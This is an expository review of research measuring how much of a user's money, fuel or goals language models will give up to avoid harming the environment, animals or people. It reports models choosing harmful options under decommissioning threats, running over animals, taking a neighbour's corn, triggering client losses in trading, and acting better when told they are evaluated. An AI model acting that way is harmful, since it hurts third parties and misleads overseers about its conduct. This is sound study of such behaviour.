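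With no pressure, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, chose the harmful option in none of the 22 irreversible scenarios, but at maximum pressure it chose that option in 77% of them. When the system prompt told the model to talk warmly about sustainability but base its decision on the near-term business figure, it chose the harmful option 91% of the time with no other pressure.

Northen and Wang then tested 21 deployed models. Averaged over the six levels, the rate of harmful choices ranged from zero for two leading models to about 93% for the worst. Eleven models also gave a usable rating of their own concern for people, living systems and AI. Six of these made choices under pressure that didn't match their stated concern. The results come from one run per model, and Northen and Wang acknowledge that using Claude to help write the scenarios may have favoured Claude models, some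 of which were among the best performers.

This experiment doesn't produce a carbon price, because a threat of decommissioning has no dollar value and the harms aren't measured in tonnes. But it suggests that telling a model to treat minimising spending as its only goal would raise a, the weight on the user's cost in the formula (w + L) / a. The implicit price would then fall even if the model's concern for the environment stayed the same. An assistant that pays $200 a tonne for a private traveller might pay close to nothing for a company that has told it to minimise travel costs.

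Training can instead make harmful choices less common. The same Qwen model chose the harmful option in only 4.5% of scenarios at maximum pressure after a small amount of further training on texts about outcomes that benefit people, nature and AI together. More intensive versions of the training were less effective, with rates of 18% and 32%. All three trained versions also passed a check for excessive caution by going ahead in all 16 scenarios where that was the right decision. A developer could therefore probably change a model's implicit carbon price, but Northen and Wang's results give no reason to expect that more training would steadily raise it.

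### No carbon test for current agents

No published study from 2026 appears to have had current models choose between travel, shopping, delivery or routing options that trade emissions against price or time. Researchers have inferred how much weight models give the environment from games, as in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), but in those games the model gives up tokens instead of a user's money.

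The tools for such a test already exist. Kireyev described each hotel by ten attributes, including price, neighbourhood, breakfast and free cancellation, but none was environmental. The shopping agents in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) responded to prices, ratings, reviews, promotions and sponsorship. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models, varying price, rating, order and nudges. Researchers could add a line for emissions to any of these tests and randomise it independently of the price.

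Hotels would be a poor place to start, though. Suppose two otherwise identical $250 rooms differ by 20 kg of carbon dioxide, and a model values carbon at $100 a tonne. The cleaner room is worth only $2 more, or 0.8% of the price. For GPT-5.4, whose weight on the logarithm of price was −7.02, a 0.8% difference changes the utility by about 0.056, so it would choose the cleaner room 51.4% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from chance would take about 5,000 choices, and more for a model that is less sensitive to price.

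Flights can differ by much more. If two otherwise identical $400 flights differed by 400 kg, the cleaner one would be worth $40 more at the same carbon price. With the same sensitivity to price, the model would choose it about two-thirds of the time, so a few dozen choices would be enough to detect the preference.

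## What will models pay to avoid harming animals and other people?

In HarvestBench, the farm game described earlier, at least three models usually use 8 units of fuel to avoid running over an animal when their instructions mention moral conduct. Without that mention, they run over nearly every animal to save 2 units. No published test gives a comparable price, in a user's money, for harm to people. The closest evidence is how models share money and what they give up to avoid hurting someone.

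### The farm game

Brazilek and colleagues ran the game in July 2026 with nine models, which made 7,201 decisions. Each model played 30 shifts, on a farm with nine farm animals and nine wild ones. A model can drive over an obstacle, swerve around it, or leave the pasture altogether, which uses much more fuel. About a fifth of swerves are free.

Rocks and hay bales are controls. A model loses 10 fuel if it hits a rock, so a model that understands the prompt should swerve. All nine models did, hitting at most 1% of the rocks. Hitting a hay bale loses no fuel and hurts nobody, so a model that steers around bales is cautious in general.

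| Model | Animals driven over | Bales driven over | Animals, without the moral criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100.0% |
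| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

Comparing the animals with the bales changes how some of these results should be interpreted. DeepSeek spared almost every animal but flattened almost every bale, so it was protecting the animals in particular. GPT-5.6 Sol spared both and explained both choices as avoiding damage. Its 0.9% therefore isn't good evidence of concern for animals.

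An animal that a model spares stays in the pasture and can block the route again. These repeat encounters made up 70% of Terra's total and none of GPT-4o mini's. Counting each animal once changes no model's rate by more than 5.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 is missing from the results because it gave no answer in 26.5% of its encounters. Its provider reported a content filter in those cases.

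### From fuel to a price

Brazilek and colleagues raised the cost of swerving to as much as 8 fuel for six of the models to find out how far above 2 fuel their prices lie. They stopped at 8 because hitting a rock costs 10 fuel. If swerving cost more than 10, hitting the rock would be the cheaper choice, and the check on whether a model understands the prices would no longer work.

Terra still spared about 95% of the animals at 8 fuel, and GPT-5 mini's choices barely changed. Both models' prices are above 8 fuel, by an unknown amount. Sonnet 5 responded most clearly, hitting 17% of the animals at 1 fuel and 38.7% at 8. It still swerved more than half the time at the top price, so its switching point is also above 8. A straight line through those two rates would reach 50% at about 12 fuel and an S-shaped curve at about 11, but nobody has tested either figure.

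At the low end, GPT-4o mini's price is below 2 fuel. Some models also drove over animals when swerving used no extra fuel. Fuel use can't explain that choice, which is dominated because it kills an animal and saves nothing.

Brazilek and colleagues also calculated price elasticities, the percentage change in a behaviour when its price rises by one percent. Sonnet 5 drove over about 19% of the animals at 2 fuel, so a fourfold price rise roughly doubled its rate:

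elasticity = ln(38.7 ÷ 19.0) / ln(8 ÷ 2) = 0.51

A 1% rise in the price of swerving therefore goes with about a 0.5% rise in the share of animals driven over. The elasticity of sparing is much smaller, about −0.2, because the same 20-percentage-point change is a smaller fraction of the 81% of animals the model had been sparing.

The choice of measure matters even more for Terra. Its elasticity is above 1 for driving over animals but only −0.026 for sparing them. Terra looks very sensitive to price on the first measure because it started from only 3 animals driven over in 712 encounters, so a few more deaths were a large percentage increase. Four of the six models had an elasticity for driving over animals that was clearly different from zero; the exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

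Fuel has no dollar price, but we can compare the fuel a swerve uses with the fuel needed to fetch a crop. At the start of a sample shift, fetching the nearest crop takes about 21 fuel, so a 2-fuel swerve uses about a tenth of that and an 8-fuel swerve uses 38%. If fuel limited the harvest, a model that uses 8 fuel to avoid an animal would be treating the animal as worth at least 0.38 of a crop.

That "if" is a serious weakness, because no tractor ever ran out of fuel. A model that swerved may have given up no corn, and when it had to choose, it couldn't tell whether fuel would run short later. The game measures how much fuel the models would use to avoid harm, but not how much corn they would give up, and corn is what the instructions told them to bring in.

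### Farm animals and wild animals

All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If the models had no tendency either way, all nine would lean in the same direction only about four times in a thousand. Every model also killed boars more often than pigs, their close relatives.

Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. If so, part of the price for a pig reflects a loss to the family that owns the farm, which isn't an externality. The wild animals are the better test because nobody in the game owns them, but opossums and mice eat crops, so a model might see killing them as a benefit to the farm. None of the models' messages while driving explains the difference.

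The result also conflicts with what models write. Brazilek and colleagues cite earlier work in which models justified harm to farmed animals but declined to justify harm to other animals. Someone relying on those answers would have predicted the wrong order on the farm.

### What the moral criterion does

The standard briefing tells the crew that its score depends on crops delivered, teamwork and morality. It doesn't define morality or mention animals. The neutral briefing leaves out the morality criterion and the two phrases that refer to it.

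This criterion raised the share of animals driven over to between 84.6% and 100% in the six reasoning models with comparable runs. Sonnet 5's runs weren't comparable because reasoning was switched off by mistake in its neutral run. Terra's implicit price fell at least fourfold, from above 8 fuel to below 2. Results for the two models without reasoning, Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini, hardly changed.

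Switching off reasoning had a similar effect. With the moral criterion still in place, Haiku 4.5 went from driving over 4.5% of the animals to 94.3%, and GPT-5 mini from 5.4% to 60.9%. Reasoning made little difference under the neutral briefing, where both models drove over more than 90% with or without it. Evidently, the models spared most of the animals only when they were both instructed to consider morality and able to reason about what that covered.

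More reasoning sometimes helped further. Sonnet 5's rate fell from 20.3% at low reasoning effort to 10.2% at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at 0.6% at every effort level. Across different models, longer reasoning did not consistently go with a lower rate. DeepSeek and Gemini reasoned at the greatest length, but the share of animals Gemini drove over was 16 times DeepSeek's.

The moral criterion was also easy to weaken. The briefing's "Controls" section had four bullets on how the tractor moves and uses fuel, left over from an earlier version of the game in which models steered square by square. Removing the section cut Sonnet 5's rate from 17.8% to about 3% and Gemini's from 38.7% to about 4%.

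Brazilek and colleagues tried to find the sentence responsible. Deleting one line from the section lowered Gemini's rate only to about 31%, and putting a single bullet back into the shortened briefing raised the rate to between 5.5% and 8.3%. A passage of the same length about the weather and the radio channel had no clear effect, so length was not the cause. Gemini's reasoning did change with the shorter briefing. Mentions of morality rose from 65% to 94% of its animal encounters, while mentions of the rule about flattening things for free fell from 54% to 32%.

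### Whose morality is it?

The models may avoid animals to get a better score rather than to spare the animals. Haiku 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that a "genuinely moral agent" would avoid hurting the pig. Under the neutral briefing, DeepSeek considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, then noted that "the briefing doesn't mention any penalty" and drove on.

In the earlier formula, (w + L) / a, a moral criterion should raise w, the concern that the model attributes to the user, because it indicates that the people in charge care about conduct. Without the criterion, w falls, and the remaining concern is too small to justify using 2 fuel. On this reading, L, the model's own added concern, is close to zero for most of the models. The neutral briefing is an imperfect test of L, though, because it twice describes flattening things as free, which a model could take as permission.

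Results from another version of the briefing support the same reading. When Brazilek and colleagues told models that treatment of animals counted towards the score, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 drove over fewer than 1% of the animals. Telling them only that the shift was an evaluation had a smaller effect. Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19.0% to 10.1%, and Haiku 4.5's small drop could have been due to chance. So the models probably hadn't already guessed that the game was about animals.

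Evidence from smaller models also suggests that reasoning helps a model follow a stated standard, whoever it protects. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave open-weight models scenarios in which breaking a rule was convenient. Thinking about the stakes before acting moved two of the models back towards the option they had judged right. In a separate set of scenarios, reasoning moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards following a written approval rule even though doing so harmed someone who wasn't present. On the farm, following the stated standard happened to serve the animals' interests as well.

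The neutral briefing may be the better guide to how an agent would behave when driving a real machine, because a company's prompt is more likely to describe the job than to list morality among three measures of success. The game also makes the decision easier by naming each animal and stating what the model would give up to spare it. Outside a game, an agent may first have to notice that an animal is there.

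### When nobody mentions the harm

The farm game contains a harm of this kind, because a neighbour's cornfield lies closer to the barn than the crew's own and nothing stops the tractors from harvesting it. All nine models took some of the neighbour's corn, and seven took more than half. The moral criterion saved many animals but had no significant effect on the theft. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that models respond to the criterion when a prompt interrupts them and sets out the choice, but the neighbour's corn appears only as another item in a list of destinations.

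In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) ran the Travel Agent Compassion test on ten models. In each of its 13 scenarios, the closest match to the user's request is deliberately a harmful outing, and none of the harm is mentioned. For example, one user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the seven options include a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, as well as flamenco and a cathedral tour.

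Picking at random would avoid the harmful outings 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 19%. An agent that gives users what they ask for would also do worse than chance, so these scores don't show that models seek out cruelty. There is no human baseline to show what a travel agent would book.

Models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid activities whose public coverage focuses on animal welfare, which is consistent with the test measuring whether a model recognises a harm. When the system prompt instead described a travel company that values "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, every model improved, by 17 to 77 points. As in the farm scenario, a general statement of values changed many choices.

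The test by Brazilek and colleagues can't give a price for avoiding harm. They swapped the prices of harmful and harmless outings only to check that cost wasn't driving the results. When a user sees flamenco instead of a bullfight, the main loss is that the outing is less relevant to the request, and relevance has no unit.

Gemini 2.5 Flash could rank above three models here but below them in the farm game if it detects hidden harms more often but pays to avoid them less often. Suppose one model detects a hidden harm 90% of the time and pays to avoid it in a third of those cases, while another detects it 30% of the time and always pays when it does. Both avoid the harm 30% of the time when nobody points it out. If the prompt states the harm and the cost, as the farm game does, the first avoids it a third of the time and the second always does.

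The disagreement may also be less reliable than it looks. Only four models were ranked, and Gemini's poor result on the farm depended on the "Controls" section. Without that section, Gemini drove over about 4% of the animals, which is hard to distinguish from the rates for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 mini.

### A dollar for someone else

A trade is easier to price when both sides are in dollars. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other cannot change the result. A player who cares only about money keeps everything. Most of the models offered close to half, but Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

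These results show how much of its own payoff a model gives up for another person. They are only indirect evidence about externalities, because keeping money you could have shared isn't the same as harming someone.

Cook and colleagues fitted a standard model of fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. When a player has x dollars and the other has a smaller amount, y, the outcome is worth:

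value = x − α(x − y)

Here α, which is different from a, the weight on the user's cost, measures how much the player minds being ahead. Losing a dollar lowers the value by 1 but also narrows the gap, which adds back α, so the net loss is 1 − α. Each dollar the other person receives also narrows the gap and adds α. The player would therefore give up at most α / (1 − α) dollars for each dollar the other person receives.

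Maverick's estimated α is about 0.17, so its price is 0.17 ÷ 0.83, or about 21 cents. Maverick would give up $1 if the other person received $5, but not if they received $4. For the other eight models with estimates, α is above 1 and the formula gives no finite price. Taken literally, such a model would give up its own money to reduce the gap even if nobody received it.

We shouldn't take that literally, because the game never tested it. Every dollar a model gave up went to the other player. At that one-to-one rate, sharing is worthwhile whenever α is above 0.5, so the offers mainly show whether a model's α is above or below 0.5.

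The 21 cents is uncertain for the same reason. The offers give only two slopes, which measure how quickly a model's choices drop off on each side of an equal split, but the fit uses them to estimate three unknowns: α, a matching dislike of being behind, and the amount of noise. An α of 0.46, with less noise and no dislike of being behind, predicts exactly the same offers from Maverick but implies a price of 84 cents. It is safer to conclude that Maverick's price is below $1 per dollar received, while the models that split evenly have prices above $1. Varying the exchange rate, so that $1 given up sometimes delivers $3 and sometimes 50 cents, would narrow the range of possible prices.

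Even these bounds depend on the model's role. Llama 4 Scout offered about 46% when it was the player, but about 1% when it advised the player. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 29% as the player and about 6% as the adviser. An assistant usually advises, so the higher figures may be a poor guide to how it would spend a user's money.

Changing the story had a similar effect. When Cook and colleagues rewrote the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, in which a trader chooses what discount to offer an institutional buyer, both Llama 4 models now offered nothing. Scout's price fell from above $1 to below it. Scout may still be consistent, since a bank has a weaker claim to a gift than a person sharing a pot of money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* goes further by putting concern for others in allocation tests on the same scale as concern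 inferred from games.

Models will also pay to punish unfairness. *Outraged AI* (2025) found that GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models punished unfair splits more often than people did, and generally responded less to the cost of punishing. Their punishment jumped as soon as a split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high as splits became more unequal, so a price per dollar of unfairness would describe their behavior badly.

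### Hurting people to reach a goal

Most tests of direct harm to people make models weigh the harm against something other than money. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig et al., 2025) put models in charge of a business and made them choose between a harmful option that met their target and a safe one that fell short. The harmful option affected 5% or 15% of people and improved results by 10% or 50%. To avoid harm, a model therefore had to give up between 0.7 and 10 percentage points of improvement for each percentage point of people spared.

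The models, all from 2025 or earlier, differed widely. Qwen3-8B chose the safe option 7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 96% of the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen models caused harm more often when the gain was larger, as they would if they put a finite price on the harm. Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 hardly responded to the size of the gain, so the test gives only a lower bound on their prices.

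As with the hay bales, a control shows that some of this was general caution. When the only damage was to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, Sonnet 4 accepted it only 13% of the time. In some models, the safe choices also depended heavily on the prompt. After Simhi and colleagues added an instruction that nothing mattered except the goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of safe choices fell from 56% to under 1%, while Sonnet 4's fell only to 90%.

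Researchers can measure how a model trades goals against harms without using money. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B compare goals by importance and, separately, harms by severity. They then gave it conflicts in which it could keep a goal only by doing harm. A weighted sum of the two scores explained more than half of the variation in conflicts they had held back for testing. The ratio of the weights shows how much more important a goal must be to offset a more severe harm. To turn that ratio into a price, researchers would need to put a user's money on the same scale as the goals.

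In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models picked memes to post in a simulated market, and some of the memes contained slurs or false claims about real people. Telling the models that they had to earn enough to stay in the market raised the rate of harmful choices by 15 percentage points on average. The models didn't know how much each meme would earn, so their choices don't imply a price. Here too, acting for someone else didn't make models more considerate of third parties. Three of the models chose harmful memes 9 points more often when they advised a client than when they invested for themselves.

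*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) measures harm to others in dollars. In its experiment, a counterparty asks a trading agent to make trades that can trigger losses for clients with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls far enough. With neutral wording, the agent went along with 5% of the requests, and clients lost a total of $0.76 million over ten simulated runs. When the counterparty's messages used blame, the agent went along with 33%, and losses reached $2.81 million. The experiment varied the wording of the request but not what the agent would lose by refusing, so it doesn't show how much the agent would give up to prevent the harm.

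## Are a model's prices consistent with one another?

A model's prices are only partly consistent with one another. When the options are a few plain numbers, models almost never choose one that is worse in every way, and their rankings rarely contradict each other. Their willingness to pay rises much less reliably with the amount of harm, and when outcomes are harder to compare, they sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Nobody appears to have checked whether prices from separate experiments are consistent.

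### Five tests

A consistent assistant never chooses a dominated option, such as a delivery that costs more and emits more than another. Some models fail even this test, for example by turning down free money for a user or driving over an animal when swerving would use no extra fuel.

If a model's prices are consistent, it avoids a harm less often as doing so takes more money or fuel. For example, an assistant that accepts a 50-cent surcharge in 25 of 50 trials shouldn't accept a 70-cent surcharge in 40 of 50. Claude Sonnet 5 followed this rule in the farm scenario, swerving less often when it took 8 units of fuel than when it took 1.

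An assistant with consistent prices should be willing to pay at least as much to avoid a larger harm as a smaller one. If it would pay up to $4 to avoid 10 kg of emissions, it should be willing to pay at least $4 to avoid 20 kg. If it has a single price per kilogram, its limit should double to $8. Scope sensitivity is the degree to which a valuation grows with the amount of harm. An assistant that would pay up to $4.00 to avoid 10 kg and $4.01 to avoid 20 kg meets the first requirement but has very little scope sensitivity.

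If a model's prices are consistent, its choices contain no cycles. An assistant's choices form a cycle if it prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the plane and the plane to the train. If it books travel for a user who holds a bus ticket, a seller could charge a small fee to swap that ticket for the train, another to swap the train for the plane, and a third to swap the plane for the bus. The user ends up with the original ticket and less money.

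Its chained prices agree with its direct ones. The assistant in the earlier trip example, which valued a kilogram of carbon dioxide at $0.20 and a minute at $0.50, should accept a delay of at most 0.4 minutes to avoid a kilogram. Suppose a direct test finds that it accepts a full minute. Three trades would then leave the user worse off:

- The assistant accepts a minute's delay to avoid 1 kg.
- It pays $0.50 to get the minute back.
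- It takes $0.20 to emit the kilogram after all.

The trip takes as long and pollutes as much as before, but the user has lost 30 cents. Currency traders look for the same kind of inconsistency. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) describes the corresponding rule in finance, under which nobody can profit by trading three assets in a cycle.

The three prices in this test have to come from separate experiments. If a researcher calculates all three from one fitted discrete choice model, the weight on dollars cancels and the prices agree regardless of what the assistant would actually choose.

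### Choosing between investments

Buchanan and Foster checked several of these properties in twelve models, using a trade-off that involves no harm. The models chose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. They had to answer with a single token, A or B.

One-token answers follow the logit rule exactly, as noted earlier, because of how a model picks its answer. It computes a score for every token it could produce, and if the answer is A or B, the usual sampling rule gives:

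probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^−((score of A − score of B) / temperature))

We get the same probabilities if we add random noise to each score and pick the highest total, provided the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Economists who study people have to assume noise of this shape and can't see the scores, but researchers can read an open-weight model's scores directly.

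However, the formula holds for any scores, including ones that depend on more than a portfolio's return and risk. The logit rule can therefore be exact even when the preferences behind it are incoherent, so Buchanan and Foster tested for coherence separately.

The models did well on the economic content. All twelve always gave the higher probability to a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. If a model preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, it usually also preferred A to C. Eleven models did so more than 95% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 86% of the time.

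The models did worse at ignoring irrelevant options. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others should leave the odds between those two unchanged, but it shifted them for every model. On a scale where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 8B came closest at 0.92, a shift of about 17% in the odds. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12, a 15-fold shift.

Among the seven open-weight models, an option's position never decided a choice in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of the choices that traded return against risk and 42% of those designed to be ties. Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the first option was equivalent to about 4.5 percentage points of return, calculated by dividing that preference by the model's weight on return. The equivalent rose to about 14 points when the model reasoned before choosing. Reasoning strengthened the position effect in all four models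 that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, and in Qwen3 8B it also switched the preference to the second option.

They then estimated how much return each model would give up to reduce risk, using this formula:

utility = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

β works like a price on risk. Start with a portfolio that has a 5% expected return and a 10% standard deviation, and double the standard deviation. Qwen3 8B, with a β of 0.0031, would need about 1 extra percentage point of return to accept the change. Ministral 3 8B, with a β of 0.0114, would need about 4.

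To test whether the method can recover a price that a model really has, Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if β were 0.0001 and 0.0045, respectively. They then estimated β from portfolio pairs that the copies hadn't seen in training, and got 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals, but the estimates miss the targets by about 4 and 3.5 times the reported standard errors, which puts both targets outside. The second estimate is still within 2% of its target. The first is 13% off, but the difference is trivial in terms of return.

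The check supports the estimation method and shows that developers can set such a price deliberately. Training also removed most of the position bias. But the test used the same kind of one-letter question as the training, so it doesn't show that the model would apply the price in a longer task, such as managing a portfolio over several months.

### One model, several rankings

Earlier work also found few contradictions. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 in 2023 to divide budgets between two goods. Its choices had an average consistency score above 0.997, where 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain them all. People scored lower on comparable tasks. With only two goods, though, a cycle of three or more choices can't occur unless two of the choices already contradict each other. With three goods, such as the money, time and carbon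 an assistant might weigh, it can.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for contradictions in less tidy choices. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of items within each of four sets of 50. Two sets had correct answers (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). The other two asked for judgments with no correct answer, about which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers used four wordings, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the options with random letters.

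Some of the choices formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chance can produce a few cycles, so Chawla and colleagues used a stricter statistical test. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If its choices come from one list of scores plus the same amount of noise for every item, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. All seven models fell short of this standard on all four tasks by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

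The test assumes that all scores are equally noisy. In the utility rankings described earlier, each outcome has its own variance, so a model can fail the test even if its choices follow a single ranking. For example, if A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10, the model picks A over B 99% of the time but A over C only 74% of the time, because C's score fluctuates so much. Unequal noise can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, however, because the model still picks the item with the higher average score more than half the time.

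Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings, each coherent on its own, and draws on one of them for any given answer. Rankings like these can form a cycle when combined, as voters' rankings can in an election. If a model ranks three options A-B-C in a third of its answers, B-C-A in another third and C-A-B in the rest, it picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

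Their statistical model estimates up to five rankings, how often each one applies, and how often the language model chooses at random. To guard against overfitting, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the language model's choices on those pairs. In most cases, predictions based on several rankings were at least as accurate as those based on one. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

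The evidence that the choices have some structure beyond a single ranking is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of rankings. The fit gave OLMo 3 7B nearly five rankings of the cities, but in trials on artificial data it recovered five rankings less reliably than four or fewer. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas, yet its choices there still failed the test for a single ranking, so a mixture of rankings cannot be the only cause of such failures.

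A model can produce several rankings because it is inconsistent about a fact, rather than because it has several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. A model that is similarly inconsistent about how much damage nitrogen does could appear to have two moral views of that damage.

If a model uses two different prices, how often it uses each can greatly affect its measured switching point, the price at which it goes from accepting most offers to rejecting most. Suppose an assistant acts on a carbon price of $50 a tonne in 60% of its answers and $500 in the other 40%. It accepts nearly every offer below $50 a tonne, about 40% of offers between $50 and $500, and almost none above that, so its switching point is $50. If the shares were reversed, the switching point would jump to $500, even though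 the two prices were the same. The average price of $230 wouldn't describe any of its decisions. A smooth curve fitted to these answers would hide the long flat stretch between $50 and $500, which is the best evidence that the assistant uses two prices.

Mixing can also make the chained prices inconsistent, even when each set of prices is consistent on its own. Suppose half of an assistant's answers imply prices of $0.05 per kilogram and $0.50 per minute, which means accepting 0.1 minutes of delay per kilogram. The other half imply $0.50 and $0.25, which means accepting 2 minutes. Dividing the average price per kilogram by the average price per minute gives 0.73 minutes, but the average delay is 1.05 minutes.

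### What people pay for more birds

Researchers have questioned people's valuations for much longer than models'. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers how much their households would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the price per bird fell from 4 cents to less than 0.05 cents.

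One explanation is that people were paying for the satisfaction of helping, which is about the same however many birds are saved. Another is that they pictured a single bird covered in oil and valued that image. Defenders of surveys blamed the design, which relied on short interviews in shopping malls. The questionnaire also described the deaths as a share of all the birds, from well under 1% to about 2%, so respondents could reasonably have treated all three numbers as small.

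After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, surveys could help determine how much a polluter owed for damage to places most people never visit, and the sums were large. A panel of economists led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded in 1993 that careful surveys could give courts a useful starting point, but that a survey was suspect if its values barely changed with the size of the damage. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman disagreed in 1994, arguing that the answers mostly expressed approval of a good cause and didn't measure preferences over outcomes, so having no number was better than having one from a survey.

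Economists never fully settled the argument, though many later surveys found that people would pay more for a larger amount of a good. The same disagreement applies to language models, since a model that endorses clean water at any price may also be expressing approval rather than a valuation.

### Do models pay more for more?

In the best test so far, *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models one of these human surveys, a published questionnaire about water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Each model advised a family of four on whether to vote for a clean-up that would cost the household a fixed annual tax for five years. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year, and each model answered ten times for every combination of tax, income and clean-up.

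Inconsistent prices are harder to excuse when the model is asked to act as an adviser. A person who offers less for a larger clean-up may have found the question hard, but an adviser who recommends paying less for a plan that delivers strictly more has made a mistake.

Two models failed a more basic test than scope, because the size of the tax hardly affected their votes. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time in the first round of 600 votes, including at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", so a habit of choosing the second answer could explain some of these yes votes. At $3,000, yes votes fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra, as expected of a buyer.

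One of the questionnaire's two tests of scope compares two plans for improving water quality. The first raises every stretch of water to at least the second-best of six quality levels, and the second raises it only to the third-best, so the first delivers everything the second does and more. The models valued the first plan at least as highly in all but one comparison, where the difference was within the noise.

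The other test enlarged the area from the household's own watershed to a region about 25 times as big that contained it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region below the watershed in five of eight comparisons. In the clearest case, Sonnet 4.5 put the region at $919 a year and the watershed inside it at $1,620. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score, but their valuations grew far less than the area did. These are the annual values for improving the water by one level, at an income of $75,000:

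| | Own watershed | Region about 25 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $2,066 |
| People in the original survey | $316 | $300 |

Both models' prices were 27% higher for the larger area than for the smaller one. People paid slightly less for the larger area, but the human figures average over watersheds of different sizes, so the comparison is rough.

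A small increase can be sensible here, because a family that swims and fishes near home may care little about a river 500 miles away. That reasoning doesn't apply to carbon dioxide, because its harm doesn't depend on where it is emitted. An assistant that paid only 27% more to avoid 25 times the emissions would have no usable price per tonne.

How strongly models respond to differences in amounts may depend on how a researcher presents the amounts. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted curves in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to some power. With a power of 1, ten times the money gets ten times the rating, while with a power of 0.2 it gets only 1.6 times the rating.

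When nine models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the powers ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. GPT-4o mini, at 0.03 or less, rated nearly every win the same. When Marks and Vollberg listed all the amounts together for GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, those models' powers rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. Despite the flat ratings in separate prompts, five of the nine models chose a gamble over a sure sum at least 94% of the time when the gamble was worth more on average.

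Those ratings concern money, so they are only weak evidence about harm. But each shopper in the bird survey also saw just one number. If models treat emissions as they treat winnings, an assistant would be more sensitive to the amounts when comparing several flights side by side than when valuing a single flight.

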